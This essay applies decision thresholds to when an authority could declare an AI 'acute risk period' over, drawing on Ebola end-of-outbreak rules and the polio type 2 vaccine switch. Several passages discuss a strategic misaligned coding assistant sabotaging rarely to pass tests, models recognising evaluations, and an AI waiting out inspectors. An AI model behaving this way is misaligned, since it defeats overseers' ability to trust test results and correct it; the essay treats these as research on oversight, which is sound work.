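An authority can never be certain that the acute risk period is over, so it has to decide how much doubt to accept. The right amount depends on how much worse it would be to declare too early than too late. Given that ratio, a few lines of algebra give the standard of proof. Meeting the standard is much harder than calculating it, and if the possible loss is large enough, the algebra implies that nobody should ever declare the period over.

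### Deriving the threshold

Suppose an authority reviews its emergency measures once a year, and each time either declares the danger over or waits for the next review. Let *q* be the probability that the danger persists. Let *E* be the extra loss from declaring now instead of waiting if the danger persists, and *W* the extra loss from waiting one more year if it doesn't.

Declaring is a mistake with probability *q*, so its expected loss is *qE*. Waiting is a mistake with probability 1 − *q*, so its expected loss is (1 − *q*)*W*. Declaring is the better choice when

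*qE* < (1 − *q*)*W*

Adding *qW* to both sides and dividing by *W* + *E* gives

*q* < *W* / (*W* + *E*)

If *E* is 1,000 times *W*, the threshold is 1/1,001. The authority should then declare only when *q* is below about 0.1 percent, that is, when it is more than about 99.9 percent sure that the danger is over.

| *E* as a multiple of *W* | Declare when *q* is below | Standard of proof |
|---|---|---|
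| 1 | 50 percent | 50 percent |
| 19 | 5 percent | 95 percent |
| 100 | about 1 percent | about 99 percent |
| 1,000 | about 0.1 percent | about 99.9 percent |
| 1,000,000 | about 0.0001 percent | about 99.9999 percent |

Only the ratio of the two losses matters, so the authority can measure them in lives, money or anything else, as long as it uses the same unit for both. A standard of 95 percent certainty is high enough only if declaring too early is no more than 19 times as bad as waiting a year too long. Suppose that a premature declaration would bring a 30 percent chance of killing all eight billion people, and that each needless year of waiting causes six million deaths. The ratio is then 400, and the threshold is a 0.25 percent chance that the period is not over. If the chance of catastrophe were only 3 percent, the ratio would be 40 and the threshold 2.4 percent.

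Doctors have used the same formula for decades. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) explains the version that the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out for patients with an uncertain diagnosis. A doctor should treat when the probability of disease is above 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and *H* is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. If the halt is the treatment, *B* is *E* and *H* is *W*. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine through intuitive weighing* gives two examples. Malaria can kill quickly, so doctors may treat it even when the patient probably has something else. Chemotherapy is so toxic that they want to be almost certain of cancer before they start. When *E* is far larger than *W*, a halt is like the malaria drug, and the authority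 should continue it even when the danger has probably passed.

Djulbegovic and colleagues warn against counting the same outcome in both the probability and the loss, which is an easy mistake to make about AI. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the danger persists, and a 30 percent chance that lifting the halt would in that case lead to catastrophe. An authority can set *q* at 10 percent and *E* at 30 percent of the loss from a catastrophe, or it can set *q* at 3 percent and *E* at the whole loss. If it combines the 3 percent with the reduced loss, it counts the 30 percent twice and underestimates the expected harm by 70 percent.

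### Deciding again next year

An authority that waits this year can still declare next year. People often compare declaring now with never declaring, which makes waiting look far worse than it is.

Bostrom's 97 percent break-even risk, for example, comes from comparing an immediate launch of superintelligence with no launch at all. Now suppose that the danger, if it persists, will be gone in a year, and that a launch before then would kill everyone. With the model's death rate, a year's wait costs the average person about 34 of the 1,400 years that success would bring, so launching now is better than waiting only if *q* is below 34/1,400, or 2.4 percent. With realistic death rates the wait costs about 10 years, and the threshold falls to 0.7 percent. The benefits are the same in both comparisons, and only the alternative has changed. (Bostrom's later models avoid this mistake, but someone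 who quotes the 97 percent in an argument about when to lift a halt makes it.)

Doctors can also put off the decision. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* describes the 1980 version of Pauker and Kassirer's model, in which a doctor does nothing if the disease is very unlikely, orders more tests if the probability is in between, and treats at once if it is likely enough. Similarly, an authority whose estimate fell in the middle range would keep its measures while it investigated.

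Waiting is a middle option only if the authority expects to learn something or the danger is likely to shrink. Otherwise, the authority will face the same decision next year, so it is choosing between declaring now and a permanent halt, and should count the losses from every future year. At a discount rate of 3 percent, an endless series of equal yearly losses is worth about 33 times the loss from one year. If *E* is 1,000 times *W*, the threshold rises from 0.1 percent to 3.2 percent. An authority that keeps choosing to wait should therefore be able to name what it expects to learn before the next review, because the stricter threshold suits only a short delay.

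### How many tests it takes

Suppose the authority starts at even odds and wants to get *q* below 0.1 percent. It might run the strongest AI system in a sealed environment, search for secret clusters of chips, or hire a team to try to build something dangerous without the inspectors noticing. Assume for now that a safe world would pass every such test, while a dangerous one would pass each test with probability *p*. After *n* independent passes, the odds that the danger persists are

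(starting odds) × *pⁿ*

If the odds of danger start at 1 to 1, the authority needs *pⁿ* to fall below 1/1,000, where *p* is the chance that a dangerous world passes each test and *n* is the number of tests. If *p* is 50 percent, ten tests are enough, because halving the odds ten times brings them to 1 to 1,024. If *p* is 90 percent, the authority needs 66 tests.

| Probability of danger before testing | Passes needed if *p* is 50 percent | If *p* is 90 percent | If *p* is 99 percent |
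|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 7 | 45 | 469 |
| 50 percent | 10 | 66 | 688 |
| 90 percent | 14 | 87 | 906 |

The quality of the tests matters much more than anyone's initial opinion. A pessimist who starts with a 90 percent estimate of danger needs about twice as many passes as an optimist who starts at 10 percent, but either needs more than 60 times as many if the tests catch danger only 1 percent of the time.

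A quiet period is particularly weak evidence that the danger has passed. If a halt would keep a dangerous world free of catastrophe for ten years with 95 percent probability, an authority that started at even odds on whether the world was still dangerous would need 135 quiet decades to reach the 0.1 percent threshold. A quiet period is better evidence that an Ebola outbreak has ended, because an ongoing outbreak would soon produce new cases.

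Real tests also produce false alarms. Kaur, a researcher at the security company APIsec, calculates the effect in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026). If a team of attackers can get harmful behaviour out of 90 percent of dangerous systems but only 10 percent of acceptable ones, each failure cuts the odds of danger ninefold, and four failures in a row lower the probability of danger from 50 percent to below 0.1 percent. If a second team succeeds against 90 percent of dangerous systems and 85 percent of acceptable ones, the authority needs 18 failures in a row to be as sure. The second team breaks more systems overall, but its results are far less useful for deciding whether a particular system is safe.

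Rare failures are the hardest to rule out. Kaur applies the same threshold rule to releasing an AI model, and calculates how many test prompts a model must answer without a single harmful response. Suppose that releasing an unacceptable model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, that the model is equally likely to be acceptable or unacceptable, and that an acceptable model gives harmful responses half as often as an unacceptable one. If an unacceptable model gives a harmful response to 1 in 100 prompts, 915 harmless responses are enough. If the rate is 1 in 10,000, the model needs about 92,000, or about 138,000 if releasing an unacceptable model would be 1,000 times as bad as a delay. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined had 2,100 prompts. Kaur still rejects the view that such tests are nearly worthless, because a few hundred prompts without a harmful response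 are good evidence against a common failure. But the failures that matter most for a declaration are probably rare ones.

### Why tests are rarely independent

All of these numbers depend on each test providing new evidence, but most tests overlap. Evaluators reuse methods, learn from the same papers and write many prompts from one template. In one of Kaur's examples, testers write 25 prompts from each template, and results within a template have a correlation of 0.1. Dividing the number of tests by 3.4 then roughly gives the equivalent number of independent tests. The 66 passes would be worth about 19 independent ones, and *q* would be around 11 percent instead of 0.1 percent.

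A flaw common to every test is worse, because more testing can't fix it. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that all the tests share a flaw that would let a dangerous world pass every one. If the odds started even, an unlimited number of passes would lower *q* only to about 4.8 percent. To get *q* below 0.1 percent, the authority would have to be at least 99.9 percent sure that its tests had no such flaw. It can gain some confidence by using very different kinds of evidence, since chip inspections and experiments on AI models are unlikely to fail for the same reason. But it is hard to imagine anyone being that sure about a whole field's methods, especially while the field is young.

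Outside reviewers examined Google DeepMind's case that its models could not yet scheme against their developers, but left numerical estimates of the strength of the evidence out of their main text. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), the numbers would have been highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. The main disagreements were in any case about whether the tests measured the right things and whether the results would carry over to real use. A panel advising on whether to declare the acute risk period over would face the same problems with a broader question.

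An AI system may also behave strategically. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, start from even odds that a coding assistant is misaligned, meaning that it has goals its developers don't want. If a misaligned assistant sabotaged 1 percent of its work at random, 1,000 clean tests would lower the probability of misalignment to less than 1 in 20,000. But a strategic assistant might choose its rate of sabotage to do as much damage as possible. In the simplest version of their model, where it can't tell tests from real work, it would do best to sabotage about 1 task in 1,000, which gives it a 37 percent chance of passing all the tests. A clean run would then lower the probability of misalignment only to about 27 percent. If the company ran 10,000 tests instead, the assistant would sabotage a tenth as much work but still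 have a 37 percent chance of passing, so the extra testing would reduce the harm without making the company any surer that the assistant is aligned.

If the assistant can always tell when it is being tested, it can behave perfectly until the tests end, so passing them proves nothing about its goals. Models in 2026 often recognise evaluations. The twelve models studied in *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) could pick the evaluation out of a random pair of transcripts between 76 and 89 percent of the time. It is less clear how much this changes their behaviour. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), from OpenAI, found that stating that an agent was in an evaluation made no significant difference to its performance, but stating what the evaluation was testing did. The six models in that study did worse in safety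 evaluations than in comparable real use. A scheming system would aim for the opposite, but the gap also shows that test results can be a poor guide to behaviour elsewhere.

### Who decides how sure is sure enough

The threshold formula is a version of an old argument in the philosophy of science. In 1953 Richard Rudner argued that scientists can't avoid making value judgements in their work. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to judge that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Jeffrey (1956) illustrates Rudner's point with an example in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*. One factory tests a sample of polio vaccine for live virus, and another tests a sample of ball bearings for roller skates. Even if the results make it equally probable that each batch is good, the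 bearings might be fit to sell and the vaccine not, because a bad vaccine does far more harm.

Jeffrey accepted that much but concluded that scientists should report the probability that a batch is safe and let the people who use it decide. The same batch might go to a doctor who treats children and to a vet who treats monkeys, and the vet can reasonably accept more doubt. If the scientist pronounces the batch safe or unsafe, the verdict may be wrong for one of them. Rudner had anticipated this reply and objected that a scientist who reports a probability of 99 percent is accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 99 percent. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses of that kind either, though he considered the objection one of the strongest against his view.

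His proposal has a practical advantage for AI, because an authority might lift different measures at different times. If allowing medium-sized training runs too early would be 50 times as bad as waiting another year, the authority can lift that limit when *q* falls below 2 percent. If dismissing the chip inspectors too early would be 10,000 times as bad, it should keep them until *q* is below 0.01 percent. The relevant *q* may also differ between measures, since medium-sized runs could be safe before large ones are. If a panel announced only "safe" or "not safe", the authority couldn't tell which measures it could lift.

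Reporting a probability also lets voters distinguish the experts' judgement from the government's. If the panel puts *q* at 0.5 percent and the government declares anyway, it is implying that a premature declaration would be less than 199 times as bad as another year's wait. Its opponents can then argue about that number without disputing the science.

Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, doubts that anyone can separate the two jobs so neatly. "Inductive risk" is the philosopher Carl Hempel's term for the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Douglas argues that scientists take this risk long before reaching a conclusion, when they choose methods, classify data and interpret results. In animal studies of whether a chemical causes cancer, for example, a strict test of statistical significance produces fewer false alarms but misses more real effects. Researchers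 who pick the strict test have chosen to risk missing a real effect rather than raising a false alarm, and the officials who read the result may never learn that there was a choice. Douglas adds that people treat scientists as authorities, so scientists share responsibility for the foreseeable harm when they are wrong.

Suppose an AI system deletes a log file in one of the 66 tests, and the evaluators can't tell whether it did so to hide what it had done or to free up disk space. If they record a pass, *q* is about 0.1 percent and the authority may declare the period over. If they record a failure, and a safe system would never fail, the danger certainly persists. A minister who received only the final percentage wouldn't know that it depended on how the evaluators had recorded one ambiguous deletion.

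Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, arguing that they must make value judgements for practical reasons. *Inductive Risk* disagrees, arguing that letting values set the threshold for evidence would probably weaken the justification of scientific conclusions. Jeffrey's division of labour seems the better starting point for a declaration, because the ratio of *E* to *W* involves choices about whose lives and interests count, and evaluators have no special authority to make those choices. But Douglas is right that a single probability hides too much, so the panel would need to publish its doubtful cases and show how *q* changes if it resolves them differently.

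Experts who estimate *q* would also need to say whether they had already raised their figure to be cautious. Experts who privately think that *q* is 0.08 percent might report 0.5 percent to be safe. A government that then applied a 0.1 percent threshold, which already allows for the danger of declaring too early, would count the same caution twice and keep the halt for longer than either the experts or the government intended.

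### If the loss has no limit

Someone who regards human extinction as infinitely bad will never find a declaration justified. As *E* grows without limit, *W*/(*W* + *E*) shrinks to zero, and no real evidence can bring *q* to zero.

A very large finite loss has almost the same effect. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) cites Bostrom's conservative estimate that 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth in the future. If a premature declaration would certainly prevent all those lives, and a year's delay would lose six million, the authority should declare only when *q* is below about 1 in 1.7 billion. Reaching that threshold doesn't take many more tests if they are independent. Starting from even odds, 31 passes are enough if a dangerous world would pass each test half the time, and 202 if it would pass 90 percent of the time. But the authority could not realistically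 reach it, because it would also have to put the chance that its tests share a flaw below about one in a billion.

The same reasoning leads to absurd results elsewhere. Häggström points out that crossing the street has a tiny chance of starting a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe, much as a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped to start the First World War. He guesses that this chance is greater than 1 in 10³⁰. Bostrom also gives much higher estimates of the number of future lives, which assume that people colonise other galaxies or live as software. Multiplying some of these estimates by that chance gives trillions of expected deaths from crossing the street. Nobody could live by such calculations, so either the numbers or the way people use them must be wrong.

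One solution is to put a limit on how bad any outcome can be. If extinction is at most a million times as bad as a year's delay, the authority can declare when *q* is below about one in a million. This restores a workable standard, but oddly, additional lives count for almost nothing close to the limit. Losing a future with a thousand trillion happy people would be hardly worse than losing one with a trillion. The authority also has to choose the limit, and when the potential loss is this large, the limit alone determines the standard of proof. Two officials who disagree only about whether extinction is a thousand or a million times as bad as a year's delay will set thresholds a thousand times apart.

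Other people would keep the large numbers and ignore very small probabilities. Häggström has some sympathy with this. He thinks a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone alive, which amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, deserves very serious weight, but he won't condemn a risk that small solely because of the calculation. Ignoring small probabilities doesn't help if *q* is 1 percent, because that chance isn't negligible and an infinite loss still rules out a declaration. The authority would have to make the danger extremely improbable, which the tests may be unable to do. It could also get round any cut-off by dividing the decision. If it ignores risks below 1 in 10,000, it could split a declaration with a 0.5 percent risk into 60 smaller steps and ignore the risk of each.

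The statistician Abraham Wald's minimax rule is even stricter because it ignores probabilities. A decision-maker following it picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If extinction can only follow from declaring, an authority using this rule will keep the halt forever. Jeffrey calls minimax "the counsel of extreme conservatism or pessimism", since it amounts to assuming that whatever you choose will turn out as badly as it can. He accepts that extreme caution is sometimes wise, but says that nobody has explained when.

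The most convincing reply is that waiting can also lead to catastrophe. Häggström quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who in 2023 said that he would accept up to a 2 percent chance of extinction from AI, because so many other things threaten humanity and advanced AI might help prevent them. (Aaronson calls this his "Faust parameter".) Häggström warns against applying such a number to one AI model at a time, since 35 releases that each carried a 2 percent risk would be more likely than not to end in extinction. But once extinction is possible on both sides, its size no longer matters, and the authority can simply compare probabilities. Suppose that a premature declaration would bring a 30 percent chance of extinction, and that each needless year of waiting brings a smaller chance *r* of something equally bad. If these losses outweigh everything else, the authority should declare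 when

*q* < *r* / (*r* + 0.3)

Ord's estimates for nuclear war, climate change and natural disasters add up to about 0.002 percent a year. Even if superintelligence would remove all three dangers immediately, the threshold would be only about 0.007 percent, or 1 in 14,000. This threshold is stricter than the 0.1 percent in the first example, but it doesn't depend on how many future people the authority counts.

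A permanent halt could also be nearly as bad as extinction. If each needless year added a 0.1 percent chance that the halt would become permanent, the threshold would rise to about 0.34 percent. Nobody has a good estimate of that chance, and people who agree completely about the danger from AI could set standards almost fifty times apart because they disagree about it.

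## How public health decides that an epidemic is over

Health officials have declared many epidemics over, and have done so too early and too late often enough for researchers to study both errors. If they declare an epidemic over too early, the disease can return after people have stopped looking for it, and if they wait too long, trade, farming and tourism suffer needlessly. Ebola is the best-studied example because it kills 25 to 90 percent of patients, depending on the outbreak, and is expensive and disruptive to control.

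### The 42-day rule

The World Health Organization (WHO) recommends declaring an Ebola outbreak over after 42 days without a new case. The count starts once the last patient has tested negative twice or has had a safe burial. WHO treats 21 days as the longest incubation period (the time from infection to first symptoms) and doubles it. Anyone the last patient infected should fall ill within 21 days. If officials miss that person, anyone that person infects should fall ill within roughly another 21 days. The rule therefore fails only if officials miss two generations of cases in a row, or if someone takes unusually long to fall ill.

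Some people infected with Ebola take longer than the supposed maximum of 21 days to develop symptoms. According to WHO's *Are the Ebola outbreaks in Nigeria and Senegal over?* (2014), 95 percent of confirmed cases in West Africa had an incubation period of 1 to 21 days, and 98 percent had one of 1 to 42 days. Doubling the waiting period to 42 days therefore covers most of the slow cases and also allows for a missed case.

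The 42 days count only if health workers actively search for new cases throughout. In Nigeria, they traced all known contacts of Ebola patients in Lagos and 98 percent of those in Port Harcourt, and they eventually linked every confirmed case to one air traveller from Liberia. A WHO subcommittee sets the date when an outbreak will be considered over, and the country's government announces the end.

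### Liberia's four declarations

WHO declared Liberia free of Ebola on 9 May 2015. Seven weeks later, a test on the body of a 17-year-old boy found the virus, and *Ebola and Its Control in Liberia, 2014–2015* reports that five more cases followed. WHO declared that flare-up over on 3 September. Another began in November, and WHO declared it over on 14 January 2016. After a third flare-up that spring, WHO made its fourth declaration on 9 June, and no further flare-ups followed.

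The January declaration covered the whole region. Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone had all gone at least 42 days without a case, for the first time since the epidemic began. But WHO's *Latest Ebola outbreak over in Liberia; West Africa is at zero* (2016) warned that more flare-ups were likely. *Enhancing Ebola Virus Disease Surveillance and Prevention in Counties Without Confirmed Cases* dates the start of the next flare-up, in Sierra Leone, to the day of the declaration.

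WHO had by then identified ten flare-ups that were not part of the original outbreak. It thought the virus had most likely persisted in survivors. In a few men it stays in the semen for as long as a year, and they occasionally infect a partner. The May 2015 declaration was premature, even if officials were right that every known chain of infection had ended, because the virus could return from a source that the 42-day count doesn't cover.

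No practical waiting period would cover that source completely. Guinea had another Ebola epidemic in 2021, and *Viral RNA persistence and long-term consequences following acute infection* describes genetic evidence that it started from a survivor who had carried the virus for about six years. If WHO doubled that period, as it doubles the incubation period, it would have to wait about twelve years.

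WHO relied on surveillance instead. According to WHO's *End of the most recent Ebola virus disease outbreak in Liberia* (2016), the June declaration began 90 days of heightened surveillance, so that health workers could find new cases before they spread. The flare-ups of 2016 were small. The largest, in Guinea, killed seven people and the one in Sierra Leone killed one, while the whole epidemic killed more than 11,000. People could correct Liberia's premature declarations largely because health workers could still recognise and contain the disease.

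### Is 42 days too short or too long?

*A Quantitative Framework for Defining the End of an Infectious Disease Outbreak* (Djaafara, Imai and colleagues, 2020) simulated Ebola outbreaks in which officials missed some cases. The simulations varied in the share of cases reported, the number of people each patient infected, and whether known patients could still infect others. In most scenarios, the chance that the outbreak was over after 42 days was below 46 percent.

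Djaafara and colleagues also found a problem with starting the count at the last patient's death or recovery. Patients who die of Ebola typically do so about eight days after their first symptoms, while those who survive take about 15 days to recover. The count therefore ends about a week sooner if the last patient dies, which leaves less time to detect any remaining cases. They propose a preliminary declaration 63 days after the last known patient's first symptoms, then 90 days of enhanced surveillance before a final declaration.

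Most of the added safety comes from the surveillance. In one set of simulations, each patient infected 0.6 other people on average. Reaching 95 percent confidence that the epidemic was over took about 72 days from the last patient's first symptoms if known patients infected nobody, and about 107 days if they were not isolated at all. The preliminary declaration would come too early in either case. But the 90 days of surveillance would have covered four real flare-ups after the West African epidemic, which began 51, 68, 78 and 80 days after a declaration.

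Hart, Buckingham and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing the timing of an end-of-outbreak declaration*, reached almost the opposite conclusion about two outbreaks in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, one that infected eight people in Likati in 2017 and another that infected 130 people in Équateur province in 2020. They estimated that when officials declared these outbreaks over, the chance of another case was only 0.12 percent in Likati and 0.01 percent in Équateur. If officials had accepted a 1 percent chance, they could have declared the outbreak over 12 days earlier in Likati and 23 days earlier in Équateur.

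The main disagreement between the two proposals is over how much risk remained. They differ less in timing than these results suggest. The actual declarations came 52 days after the last patient's first symptoms in Likati and 67 days after in Équateur. Djaafara and colleagues' rule would have delayed the Likati declaration by 11 days but allowed a preliminary declaration in Équateur four days earlier than the actual one.

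### Undetected cases and other assumptions

Hart and colleagues assume that officials found every case. A short calculation shows why this matters. In a simple model, the chance of at least one more case is

1 − exp(−*Rγ*)

where *R* is the average number of people each patient infects and *γ* is the amount of infectiousness left in past cases. A newly infectious patient adds 1 to *γ*, and the contribution shrinks towards zero as time passes. If *Rγ* is 0.05, the chance of another case is about 5 percent. If officials have found only half the cases, the true *γ* may be twice as large, which raises the chance to nearly 10 percent. The increase is larger if the missed cases are more recent than the known ones.

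*Real-time inference of the end of an outbreak* (Ogi-Gittins, Polonsky and colleagues, 2025) applied this model to an Ebola outbreak of 54 cases in Équateur in 2018. Officials declared the outbreak over and withdrew the response team on 24 July. If they had found every case, the risk of another would have fallen below 5 percent by 23 July. If they had found 80 percent of cases, the risk would not have fallen that low until 6 August. If they had found half, it would not have done so until 27 August, and the team would have left about five weeks too early by the 5 percent standard.

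But missed cases can't explain all of the disagreement. Even with perfect reporting, the risk in this model doesn't fall to 1 percent until 6 August, 13 days after the actual declaration, while in Hart and colleagues' model it falls to 1 percent well before the declarations they studied. The outbreaks differed, and so did the assumptions about how Ebola spreads. Ogi-Gittins and colleagues assume that once the response team leaves, each patient infects about 2.8 others, as in the weeks before the team arrived, whereas Hart and colleagues assume 0.95.

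Officials deciding whether to lift their measures need the higher number. Plank, Hart and colleagues (2025), in *Estimation of end-of-outbreak probabilities*, estimate that each patient infected only 0.3 to 0.4 others on average while the team was there. Suppose *γ* has fallen far enough that the risk of another case is 5 percent if the team leaves. With the team still working, the same formula gives a risk of only about 0.6 percent. An official who used the second figure to decide whether to send the team home would underestimate the risk about eightfold.

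Hart and colleagues also assume that a few patients infect many people while most, about 72 percent with their figures, infect nobody. If all patients were equally infectious, 39 percent would infect nobody. Uneven spread makes an outbreak more likely to die out by chance, so a period without new cases is stronger evidence that it is over. But Plank and colleagues point out that an outbreak that survives may grow very fast. An authority might therefore want a higher standard of proof even though the danger is more likely to be over.

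It is also unclear how much missed cases affect the date. Plank and colleagues studied the same 2018 outbreak with a more flexible model and reached 95 percent confidence that it was over on a date between 22 and 30 July, whether they assumed that officials had found 80 percent of cases or all of them. For New Zealand's first COVID-19 outbreak, assuming that officials had found 40 percent of cases instead of all of them moved the date by only five days. Ogi-Gittins and colleagues also criticise Djaafara and colleagues for simulating missed cases only after the last known case, although some may have occurred earlier.

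Hart and colleagues' figures of 0.12 and 0.01 percent are probably too low, since some cases usually go unreported. The chance was below 46 percent in most of Djaafara and colleagues' simulations, but this isn't a measured success rate for real declarations. Neither model includes survivors who pass on the virus long after recovering, though in Liberia such transmission may have mattered more than anything in the models.

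### Letting the evidence set the date

A fixed waiting period gives a different level of confidence in every outbreak. *An exact method for quantifying the reliability of end-of-epidemic declarations* (Parag, Donnelly and colleagues, 2020) proposes declaring an epidemic over when the estimated chance that it has ended reaches a chosen level, such as 95 percent. The method uses recent case numbers to estimate how easily the disease is spreading, calculates the chance of no new cases on each future day, and multiplies those chances together to get the chance that the epidemic is over. In 1,000 simulated Ebola epidemics, the wait needed varied widely even though the underlying pattern of transmission was the same.

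Parag and colleagues also prove that, in their model, missing cases at random makes a declaration come too early. A government that cuts back on testing can therefore reach its target sooner without making anyone safer. In the same model, mistaking imported cases for local ones makes the declaration come too late, because the disease appears to be spreading locally more than it is.

A flexible date can also fail when there are few data. *Exact calculation of end-of-outbreak probabilities using contact tracing data* (Bradbury, Hart and colleagues, 2023) applied two methods to the Likati outbreak as it would have looked on 17 April 2017, 21 days after the only case reported by then. The first method gave an 87 percent chance that the outbreak was over, and the second gave 96 percent. By 2 May there had been six more cases. An authority using the second method with a 95 percent standard would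 have declared the outbreak over too early, whereas under the 42-day rule it would have waited. This one error doesn't show that the method is bad, because a 96 percent forecast should be wrong one time in 25.

The fixed rule is also harder to manipulate, since anyone can check whether 42 days have passed. A reasonable compromise would be to require both a minimum wait and a high estimated probability that the outbreak is over. The minimum wait would prevent a hasty declaration based on one or two cases, but it would lose some of the time that a flexible date could save.

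### What the thresholds say about the two errors

If an authority declares an epidemic over when the chance of further cases is *q*, the formula for the standard of proof implies that the authority treats declaring too early as (1 − *q*)/*q* times as bad as declaring too late.

| Chance of further cases at the declaration | Where the figure comes from | Implied weight of an early error |
|---|---|---|
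| more than 54 percent | 42-day rule in most of Djaafara and colleagues' scenarios | less than 0.9 times a late one |
| 5 percent | a common threshold in these studies | 19 times |
| 1 percent | a stricter threshold | 99 times |
| 0.12 percent | Likati, as estimated by Hart and colleagues | about 830 times |
| 0.01 percent | Équateur in 2020, as estimated by Hart and colleagues | about 10,000 times |

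Officials followed the same rule in Likati and Équateur without choosing the weights it implies, which differ by a factor of twelve. An early error is unlikely to have been twelve times worse in one place than in the other. If Djaafara and colleagues' scenarios are realistic, the rule even implies that needless waiting is worse than letting Ebola return.

A late error here means waiting needlessly until the next review. A 1 percent threshold therefore treats an early error as just as bad as 99 needless weeks of restrictions if officials review the situation weekly, or 99 needless years if they review it yearly. An AI authority that borrowed a percentage from epidemiology without considering how often it would review its decision could end up with a very different standard.

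By Hart and colleagues' dates, the last 12 days of waiting in Likati lowered the risk of a flare-up after the declaration by about 0.9 percentage points. If those days would have prevented the harm from a flare-up, they were worthwhile only if a flare-up would have done at least as much harm as about 1,400 days of continued measures, or nearly four years. In Équateur, 23 days lowered the risk by about one point, so a flare-up would have had to do as much harm as more than six years of measures. It seems unlikely that a flare-up with half a dozen cases would do that much harm, but another epidemic that kills 11,000 people plausibly would.

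The average harm therefore depends heavily on rare, large outbreaks. *Potential benefits of adaptive control strategies are outweighed by costs*, a simulation study of an animal disease, found that being able to ease controls during an outbreak did not change the cost in 97.5 percent of cases. In the worst 2.5 percent, it made outbreaks more expensive once the cost of culling recovered and vaccinated animals was included.

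### The polio vaccine withdrawal

Removing protection against a disease can be a mistake even when officials are right that the disease is gone. Poliovirus has three types, and the last known case of wild type 2 was in India in 1999. An international commission certified wild type 2 as eradicated in September 2015. The following spring, 155 countries and territories switched from an oral vaccine against all three types to one that left out type 2.

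Health authorities had a good reason to withdraw the type 2 part of the oral polio vaccine. The vaccine contains weakened live virus, which can spread from child to child where few people are immune and eventually regain the ability to paralyse. The type 2 part was causing most of the outbreaks that started this way, even though the wild virus it protected against no longer existed. Waiting to withdraw it would have continued to harm children.

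But some vaccine-derived type 2 virus was still circulating when countries made the switch. Children born afterwards had much less protection against it, and a shortage of injected vaccine left many with none. Planners had expected some outbreaks and stockpiled a type 2 oral vaccine to stop them, but vaccination campaigns were often too slow or too small, and the live virus in the vaccine sometimes started new outbreaks. After the switch, type 2 outbreaks paralysed more than 3,000 children in over 40 countries. A draft evaluation commissioned by the global eradication programme and released in 2024 called the switch an "unqualified failure".

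Wild type 2 has never returned, so the certification was correct. But it covered only the wild virus, and children needed to be safe from every kind of type 2 virus without the vaccine. The error became harder to fix each year, because more children were born who lacked immunity and the best tool for protecting them could spread the virus further.

Some of the failure came from poor preparation rather than the decision to withdraw the vaccine. Countries could have stopped the existing outbreaks first, vaccinated more children before the switch, and responded faster afterwards. The evaluation didn't conclude that they should have kept the old vaccine forever.

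### What carries over to AI

An AI authority would face the same problem as the polio programme if it certified too narrow a claim. Suppose inspectors establish that no laboratory is training a system above a certain size. Smaller systems already in use might still become dangerous when people combine or modify them.

The methods for dealing with undetected cases are useful too. Before treating a quiet year as evidence of safety, an authority could test its inspectors by hiding harmless clusters of chips and seeing how many they find. If they find only half of them, the authority should assume that they also miss many real ones. It could also make a preliminary declaration and keep its inspectors until the final one. It could let a technical body set the conditions in advance and leave the government to announce the result.

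The numbers themselves don't apply to AI risk. Epidemiologists can estimate how quickly Ebola spreads because they have data on thousands of patients. Nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes, so if a model gave 99.88 percent confidence that the acute risk period was over, that precision would come from the model's assumptions.

AI also has no known incubation period, so officials have no maximum to double when they decide how long to wait. A dangerous system might cause harm within hours of its release, or behave well for years until it had an opportunity to cause harm. Unlike a virus, a secret project or an AI system that understood its situation could deliberately wait for inspectors to leave, and a quiet period of any fixed length might only show an adversary how long to wait.

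The most important difference is that Liberia declared its epidemic over too early three times and could still recover. Each flare-up began with a few patients, and infections took about two weeks to pass from one person to the next, so health workers had time to respond. Officials also learned from these errors about survivors and why surveillance had to continue. An AI authority could similarly learn from small accidents, for instance by recording how long developers take to discover that a released model is misbehaving. The longest recorded delay would set a minimum for its surveillance period. However, failures in the most dangerous systems might take longer to appear, and the first such failure could leave nobody able to correct the mistake.

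## Irreversible losses and the value of waiting for evidence

An authority that waits can usually still declare the danger over a year later, but one that declares too early may never be able to correct the mistake. When a choice is irreversible and more evidence is coming, waiting is worth more than a simple comparison of losses suggests. Economists worked this out in the 1970s for decisions about land. The same reasoning can also favour an early declaration, if a halt might become permanent or if lifting it is the only way to get the evidence.

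### The extra value of keeping a choice open

In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied whether a government should allow development that would permanently destroy a natural area. If the government preserves the land this year, it can choose again next year with new evidence, but it loses that option if it builds. Analysts had usually ignored this difference and recommended whichever choice had the larger average benefit.

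Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, derives the result for a decision with two periods, and the derivation carries over to a halt on AI. Let *D* be the value of declaring next year and *K* the value of keeping the measures, neither of which anyone knows today. If the authority will know both before it chooses, it can expect E[max(*D*, *K*)], where E stands for the average over everything that might turn out to be true. If it learns nothing, it has to pick whichever option is better on average. The option value of waiting is the difference:

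E[max(*D*, *K*)] − max(E[*D*], E[*K*])

The value of the evidence is never negative, because choosing the better option in each case is at least as good as choosing the same option in every case. It is zero if no possible evidence would change the decision. This holds even if the authority doesn't dislike risk.

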